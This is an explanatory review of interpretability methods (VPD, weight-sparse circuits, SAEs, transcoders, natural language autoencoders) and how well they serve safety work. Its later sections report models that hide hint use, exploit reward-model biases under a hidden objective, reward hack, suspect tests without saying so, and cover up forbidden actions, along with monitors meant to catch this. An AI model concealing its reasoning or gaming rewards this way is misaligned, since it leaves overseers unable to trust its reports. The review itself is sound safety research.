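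The larger graph is also incomplete, since adversarial masks lower its probability to 0.443. The results were similar for "The prince lost his crown", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Adversarial pruning kept 160 subcomponents, and adversarial masks lowered the probability to 0.383. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess graph, 95 appear at the same positions in the prince graph, including the path from "lost" that promotes pronouns. Plain pruning again kept six subcomponents. When the team ran the princess prompt with the six from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his", which suggests that male pronouns are its default.

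Some of the damage under adversarial masks may come from chance interference, which is easier to exploit on a single prompt than on many. A second example gives evidence that does not depend on an adversary. After "< u , v", the model closes the bracket with a probability of 0.547. Plain pruning kept only 14 subcomponents for this prediction, while adversarial pruning kept 158, including five that write the second attention layer's output at "v". Removing those five from the full model lowers the probability to 0.015, so the model needs them. Removing them from the adversarially pruned graph lowers it to 0.021 under adversarial masks, but leaves it at about 1 when everything outside the graph is off, so they would look dispensable in the plain test.

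The team expects the same problem wherever researchers find circuits by masking without an adversary, which covers a large part of the literature.

### How strong the adversary should be

The full VPD decomposition also fails if the search for damaging masks runs long enough. The team measured the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the masked model:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
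|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 vocabulary tokens would have a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277$, or about 10.8. At 160 steps the masked model is thus much worse than random guessing, even though the masks reduce only subcomponents classified as unimportant in the decomposition.

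Part of the reason may be that an adversary can add up individually harmless noise in a model in superposition. This problem grows with model size. In the earlier example of 100 subcomponents, the worst mask changed the output about 17 times as much as a typical random one. For $N$ such subcomponents the ratio is $\sqrt{3N}$, so for 10,000 it would be about 170. If researchers demanded full robustness, larger models would fail by more even if each subcomponent were just as harmless.

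The test can also be too strict because the adversary may remove one subcomponent of a mechanism and keep another, which nobody using the decomposition would want to do. Causal importance is close to a yes-or-no judgement, although effects vary in size. The team suggests replacing this judgement with a sliding scale, so that researchers could choose between a short, rough description and a longer, more accurate one.

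Even allowing for these arguments, the published decomposition probably has real flaws that recur across texts. In the team's test, the adversary had to use the same mask settings for all 128 texts in a batch, so chance noise on individual texts is unlikely to explain such a complete collapse.

### Small circuits in weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues trained transformers to have very few nonzero weights, and the complete circuits they report in them are among the smallest in any language model. Their circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine links. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines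 the closing mark.

Another circuit, with seven nodes and four links, determines whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, which gives a rough measure of how deeply the list is nested. A second head turns this average into a yes-or-no answer.

This account predicts two mistakes. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list with two brackets. A very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close it with only one. The unpruned model makes both mistakes. This is better evidence than any ablation score in the paper, because the researchers predicted how the whole model would behave on inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

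However, these are favourable cases. The researchers chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each circuit. To make the bracket circuit this small, they removed some parts by hand and rescaled two nodes to compensate. They also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that seemed redundant. The circuit's six channels have 283 links to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 links in total, and the circuit uses nine of them, so researchers might have found it without choosing a task first.

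Gao and colleagues also tested completeness by ablating a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, which severely damaged performance on the circuit's task. They concede that their circuits would not pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test. It requires that any two activations treated as equivalent in the explanation be interchangeable, and that any node treated as irrelevant be replaceable with its value on any other input. Mean ablation tests only one replacement value for each irrelevant node. Gao and colleagues argue that it is still unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, since unusual activations should harm performance much more often than help it.

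### What a replication found

That argument holds for removals chosen at random, but pruning selects the removals that help. A replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program shows that this selection can matter a great deal. The replication used weight-sparse models trained on simple stories and pruned on three tasks. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than dense ones on the two pronoun tasks, though the advantage was weaker for predicting question marks. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

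The author then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. In the original task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Leo ran," and must continue with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right answer more than 95% of the time. The original task took about ten nodes, so circuit size does carry some information. But the full model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled a new mechanism from the model's parts.

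Some parts of the circuits for the real tasks also functioned differently after pruning. One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning. An attention head that attended to the earlier name in the full model attended equally to every word in the pruned one. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded strongly only to names, so the head's attention to other words did not matter.

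The clearest failure came from prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him", for Leo. The author pruned only on prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. On those prompts, matching the first person's gender works as well as choosing the opposite of the second person's, but the two rules disagree when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must mostly use the first rule or something similar. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached a low loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, which means they used a rule that the full model doesn't use.

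Normalisation may be part of the cause, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before its final step. Suppose the full stream has length 100 and a component of 2 towards the right word. After rescaling to length 1, that component is 0.02. If pruning shrinks the stream to length 4 and the component to 1, the rescaled component is 0.25. Pruning has halved the component, but its effect after rescaling is more than 12 times as large. When the author kept the rescaling factors from the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Keeping those factors improved performance on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worsened it in the smaller, so normalisation is not the whole problem.

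The author concludes that the pruning method is at fault and that the results are weak evidence about whether weight-sparse training is a good idea. To learn whether sparse models have smaller faithful circuits, researchers would need a pruning method that finds faithful ones. The results also don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong. The replication used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits in almost every test, but the author later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation and checked their three main circuits by hand. But their finding that sparse models have circuits about 16 times smaller is an average over 20 tasks, and it depends on automatic pruning for all of them.

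### Circuits made of neurons or SAE latents

Small circuits can be found among a model's ordinary neurons, without special training or a learned dictionary. Arora and colleagues searched the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B using sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb that follows has to agree with "secretaries". They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, then tested them on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect sufficiency and completeness, making these circuits about as small as ones built from SAE latents.

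Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs for two reasons. They used the MLP layers' outputs as the baseline, although individual coordinates of an output vector have no special role. The neurons' activations do, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, and using them made circuits about 100 times smaller. The other reason was the method of estimating each neuron's effect. Arora and colleagues used relevance patching, or RelP, which computes gradients through a simplified model. It treats the attention patterns, the normalisation and part of each neuron's activation function as constants, which removes much of the noise in ordinary gradients. The effect of a neuron with activation $v$ is then

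$$\Delta v \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in its activation between the two sentences of a pair. The final tests use the original model, so the simplification affects only which neurons the method selects.

This result weakens the case for learning a dictionary to find small circuits. However, the circuits contain only MLP neurons, so the attention layers keep running and don't count towards circuit size. The tests also mean-ablate whole sets of neurons at once, so they can't rule out the cancellations that VPD's adversary exploits. Nobody has reported an adversarial test of these circuits.

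Another problem with SAE circuits is that they usually include error nodes, as attribution graphs do. In the comparison by Arora and colleagues, an error vector could enter an SAE circuit as one node, whatever computation it contained. Shi and colleagues report that when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream from their SAE circuits, the model was severely disrupted and no circuit could restore its full performance. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP layers did less harm. An SAE circuit can therefore score well on sufficiency even if much of the computation happens in nodes that nobody has interpreted. Shi and colleagues found no comparable audit of cross-layer transcoders or attribution graphs.

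Even a circuit that passes both tests may reveal little about a particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) add two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts recur across examples of the task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms the task more than removing another task's circuit would. They tested both requirements on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they selected the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effects, then defined the task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of the examples.

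When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP layers, a task's circuit typically included 78% to 89% of the parts selected for a single example, depending on how the researchers estimated effects. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did, and circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers.

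The results reversed when the parts were single neurons. Removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another's, but the circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example. The cut-off may explain some of this inconsistency across examples, since selecting 10% of these models' neurons means selecting at least 23,000, many of which probably have tiny effects. Still, neurons recurred much less than larger parts at every cut-off tested, down to 1%. Removing the few neurons that did recur lowered accuracy by about 50 points more than removing a random set of the same size, a comparison that controls for the harm any large removal does.

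Arora and colleagues found small circuits using sentences built from fixed templates. The same neurons probably recur across such sentences, so circuits for more varied tasks may be larger. Li and Subramani also report preliminary evidence that circuits of learned latents are no better at being both consistent and specific.

The choice of attribution method also affects which circuit is found. Li and Subramani compared RelP with a method based on ordinary gradients. For the same task, the two methods found circuits of heads and layers that shared only 23% of their combined parts. The circuits that the gradient-based method found for two different tasks shared 56%.

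## What each approach has done for safety work

Even a circuit that is small, faithful and specific to its task may not help make a model safer. Safety researchers want to detect a worrying behaviour, explain why a model shows it, or change it. They already have tools that take little effort for each of these, such as linear classifiers, prompts and fine-tuning. Most of the evidence on whether sparse methods do better concerns SAEs.

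### SAE latents as detectors

A linear probe detects a concept by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector. If SAE latents correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses a few latents instead of the activation vector should need fewer training examples and be less affected by bad ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another.

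For each task, they recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of every prompt. They then chose the $k$ latents ($k$ = 16 or 128) whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those latents. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression.

Anyone who tries many SAE probes on the same test data will find some that beat the baseline by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by picking the probe that did best on validation data and then scoring it on new examples, as a practitioner would. If SAE probes are useful, adding them to the options should improve the final score. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly.

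SAE probes also gave no meaningful average improvement in any of three harder tests. The researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the training labels.

SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression on eight tasks in which the test prompts were changed, for instance by translating them. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation. A safety monitor built on such a latent could miss the same content in another language.

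An earlier Anthropic report had found SAE probes slightly better than baselines on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain this. The Anthropic probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and the baseline did the same with each coordinate of the raw activations, although individual coordinates probably have no special meaning. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use the whole prompt but kept the baselines to the last token, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. They then gave the baselines a better way to use the whole prompt:

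$$\text{score} = \sum_t \text{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v).$$

The learned vector $q$ sets each token's weight, and $v$ scores the token. The SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

SAEs did somewhat better at revealing bad data. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with a standard grammar dataset were mislabelled. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences from the dataset, they rejected 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also found many of the errors, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because a classifier with one input is less able to fit wrong labels.

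This is strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a known concept when labelled examples are available. It is weaker evidence against using them when researchers don't know what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even a model's true features might make only slightly better probes than raw activations. Better SAEs may not help much. Across eight SAE designs released over about 14 months, newer ones scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant.

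Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the change of strategy the team had made by December. The team's results are not fully independent of the study of 113 tasks, since three of the post's authors also worked on that study.

### Monitoring models in use

Researchers at Anthropic use SAEs when they have seen a worrying transcript but don't know what was happening inside the model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains that they look for important latents in the transcript, such as ones for distress or for awareness of being tested. They can then use these latents as probes on other transcripts or as nodes in attribution graphs.

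The main difficulty is the number of activations to examine. A 500-token reply with 100 active latents per token has 50,000, and many of them concern syntax or particular words. For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers narrowed the list by comparing contrasting prompts, but they still find the process unwieldy.

Fellows at Anthropic averaged the residual stream over each turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, so that each turn has one set of active latents. In one test, a model wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judged that the turn-averaged latents described a turn more completely 77% of the time. But they were worse for telling turns apart, with 74% accuracy at picking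 the right turn out of ten, compared with 95% for ordinary latents.

A language model given only this transcript would also detect the wrong answer. Latents are worth the extra effort only if they reveal something the text doesn't show.

Simple probes can also detect reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models do this, and the company built probes that detect the signal in real time. Goodfire also develops VPD, so its choice of probes suggests that parameter decomposition is not yet its preferred tool for monitoring.

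### Transcoders as anomaly detectors

Researchers can also use a transcoder to look for changes that fine-tuning made to a model. They train the transcoder on the original model, run it on the fine-tuned one, and see where its predictions get worse.

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar tried this on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B after using reinforcement learning to make it exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, but its written reasoning never mentioned a hint. They then analyzed this model with public cross-layer transcoders made for the original Gemma.

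The transcoders' errors pointed to new computation concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two latents fired on every test prompt in the fine-tuned model and on none in the original, so they may be part of the mechanism that hides hints. The pattern of extra error was almost the same whether the hint was right or wrong, with a correlation of 0.971. Singhal and Kumar conclude that the model conceals hints in the same way regardless of their content.

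The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion. They also report that the hint-specific part of the change was about ten times smaller than the total change from fine-tuning, and that the transcoders could not separate it from harmless format changes. If most of the change has nothing to do with hints, right and wrong hints will produce similar patterns however the model treats them. The two latents might also be responding to the new format.

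Transcoder error can also rise without any new computation. In Goodfire's tests, transcoders made much larger errors on inputs unlike their training data, even though the original layers had not changed. Fine-tuning in an early layer could therefore raise the error in later layers that still work as before. Comparing the two models' activations or weights directly would be a useful baseline and requires no transcoder. For anyone who already suspects hints, the gap between 98% and 38% is much clearer evidence than the transcoder errors.

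### Explaining and auditing behaviour

Attribution graphs have explained some specific behaviors of production models, such as which latents determine whether Claude 3.5 Haiku treats a question about a person as one it can answer. A more recent case involves a different kind of tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

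An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation vector $h$ into a text $z$ of less than 500 tokens, and the other turns the text back into a vector. Training reduces the average of

$$\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2,$$

where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the vector rebuilt from the text. This is the same reconstruction error that SAEs minimise, but a short text takes the place of a short list of latents. The texts preserve 60% to 80% of the variance. Like an SAE, an NLA describes activations, not the computation that produced them.

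In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph between SAE latents. Latents for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" latent from the tool's output when the model answered.

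Asking the same question without a tool would be simpler and would probably show that the model can do the sum, but not that it did so in this conversation or that its own result outweighed the tool's. Attribution graphs are well suited to questions like this, where two sources compete to determine one output.

Finding the reason for a behaviour is harder when researchers don't have a specific hypothesis to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models (models that score another model's answers during training), such as liking recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. A language model acting as an automated auditor had to discover that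 the model knew it was exploiting reward-model errors.

In an earlier test, auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the audited model, but failed with one whose training data did not include the documents about the study. For the later test, the researchers trained both an SAE and an NLA on generic text. The SAE did not reliably help in any setup. It had latents for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. Auditors with an NLA could find the underlying cause without access to any training data, although the NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual biases they found.

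The comparison does not show how much of the NLA's advantage comes from using text instead of sparse latents. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study, while the SAE learned only from generic text. The choice of layer also mattered, since the text from an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. The comparison is still a fair test of the two tools in practice, because an auditor of a real model could also start an NLA from that model.

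Searching the training data, a much simpler tool, worked well for auditors who could search only the first part, which contained the invented documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no further benefit. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse because they mostly looked in the later parts.

### Changing behaviour

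Results for SAEs are also mixed here. Kantamneni and colleagues review several earlier studies. In one, when labelled data were scarce, switching off SAE latents was more effective than baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). In another, researchers used circuits of SAE latents to remove a bias from a classifier. But holding latents at fixed values was less effective than baselines at removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Each success concerns a single case, and the baselines varied in rigour.

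The simple alternative is a steering vector, made by subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which one pair of prompts was enough. Anthropic made vectors for Opus 4.6 similarly, using a prompt that told the model it was being tested and a matched control. Adding or subtracting these vectors changed how often the NLA's texts mentioned a test.

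VPD allows more precise intervention because each subcomponent is part of the model's own weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the Goodfire team edited one subcomponent by hand so that their small model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The model should predict "o" after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but its predictions after ordinary colons should not change, so a rule based only on the colon token would not be enough.

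The team found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, and chose one of them. They kept the direction $v$ that it reads, so that the edit would act on the same tokens as before, and replaced the direction $u$ that it writes:

$$W' = W - u v^{\top} + u' v^{\top}, \qquad u' = -\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}.$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction that raises the score of "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The edited piece writes $(v \cdot x)\,u'$, so the minus sign makes it raise the score of "o" when $v \cdot x$ is negative, as it presumably is on emoticons.

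For comparison, the team fine-tuned low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the existing weights. The adapters learned to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon and to leave the surrounding text unchanged. The team measured side effects both on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on other tokens across the whole dataset:

| Adapter's training examples | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across the dataset |
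|---|---|---|
| 10 | Adapter better than the hand edit | Hand edit better than the adapter |
| 947 | Adapter better than the hand edit | Adapter better than the hand edit |

The hand edit is therefore most attractive when there are few labelled examples, or when someone needs to know exactly what has changed. Even this advantage is limited, because the hand edit required a full decomposition of the model first, although researchers could reuse it for other edits. The adapter baseline also depended on the decomposition, since the team used the emoticon subcomponent to find its training examples. Emoticons are easy to find in text without it, but examples of a subtler behaviour might not be.

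The team says they cherry-picked the example because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents only for emoticons. They also used the first editing technique they tried, and suggest that a better choice of $u'$ would interfere less with the model's last layer. The edit shows that a person can use a subcomponent's description to make a predictable change, but it doesn't establish that this would work for a dangerous ability in a large model, where the relevant weights may be spread over many subcomponents.

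### Mechanisms that are seldom active

Each of these studies compares one sparse method with simpler tools or with NLAs, and none compares the different kinds of sparsity with each other on a safety task. The main papers on JSAEs, MOLTs and weight-sparse models report measures such as reconstruction, readability and circuit size. We therefore have to rely mostly on the methods' training objectives to judge which would be most likely to find a rare mechanism, such as one for deception.

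All of these objectives average over tokens, so a mechanism that is rarely active has little influence on them. Suppose that a feature adds a vector of length $a$ to the activations on a fraction $f$ of tokens, and that an SAE has a flat penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent. If no other latent covers the feature, giving it one lowers the average loss by

$$f\,(a^2 - \lambda).$$

When $a^2$ exceeds $\lambda$, this saving is positive no matter how rare the feature is, so a large enough dictionary should include it. But an equally strong feature that is ten times as common saves ten times as much, so when latents are scarce, the rare one is likely to be left out. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on artificial data, in which several kinds of SAE recovered almost none of the rare features.

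One reader of the VPD work worried that the mechanisms most worth understanding are active too often for parameter decomposition, which seems to rely on each part mattering on only a few tokens. The reader guessed that circuits for deception might be active on about one token in 10,000 of pretraining text, not one in 10 million, and much more often after later training if they were driving dangerous behaviour. If so, a sample of 100 million tokens would contain about 10,000 examples instead of ten, which should be enough to learn from. The problem would then be whether a method that looks for rarely used parts can describe a frequently used one.

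VPD can do this at least sometimes, since its subcomponent for attention to recent tokens is important almost everywhere. Its frequency loss only gently discourages such subcomponents. When a subcomponent's total importance rises from 10 to 1,000, the penalty per use rises only from about 3.5 to 10. More seriously, no description will be short if many general mechanisms act on every token. The reader doubted that transformers are very sparse, but thought that small transformers might still have satisfying sparse explanations, because the world they model can probably be explained that way.

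The methods also differ in what happens to a mechanism they miss. With an SAE or a transcoder, it ends up in the reconstruction error, which researchers can examine only on inputs where the mechanism is active. A JSAE has the same weakness, because its extra penalty covers only links between active latents. In a MOLT, a rare operation might share a matrix with common ones, and researchers reading the text that opens the matrix's gate would then mostly see evidence of the common ones.

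In VPD, the subcomponents and the remainder always add up to the original weights, so a rare mechanism has to be somewhere among them. Researchers can inspect these matrices without an input that triggers the mechanism, but recognising it is hard without examples of what activates it. The importance network could also wrongly class the mechanism as unimportant on a kind of input that was absent from its training data.

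Researchers study a weight-sparse model directly, rather than through an approximation that could omit a mechanism. But they find its circuits by pruning on tasks they have chosen, so they can easily overlook a behaviour they haven't thought to test. If they use a bridge to study an existing dense model, the sparse model may also fail to reproduce the dense model's rare behaviours.

Training on text that contains the behaviour helps, as the earlier SAE audit showed. But researchers need either some idea of what they are looking for or access to the data that caused the behaviour.

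### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed CLTs and MOLTs, has moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully decomposing a model has proved difficult, but turning its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

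One reason for the change is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the model was representing when it acted.

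NLAs have already been useful in safety work. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian well before it wrote anything in Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They found such examples in the data.

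NLAs also picked up signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test when it did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the NLA's text for any of those tokens showed such suspicion. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. They also flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, and all of the flagged ones were conversations about designing evaluations. On a test designed to tempt the model into blackmail, however, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model stated it, partly because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

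The texts often include false details, so they are not fully reliable evidence. For example, a text may name a king whom the original passage never mentions, though the passage is about his dynasty. Claims are more often true when they concern general themes or recur over several tokens. But researchers can check these patterns only for claims about the input, and the claims that matter most for safety are about what the model is thinking. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
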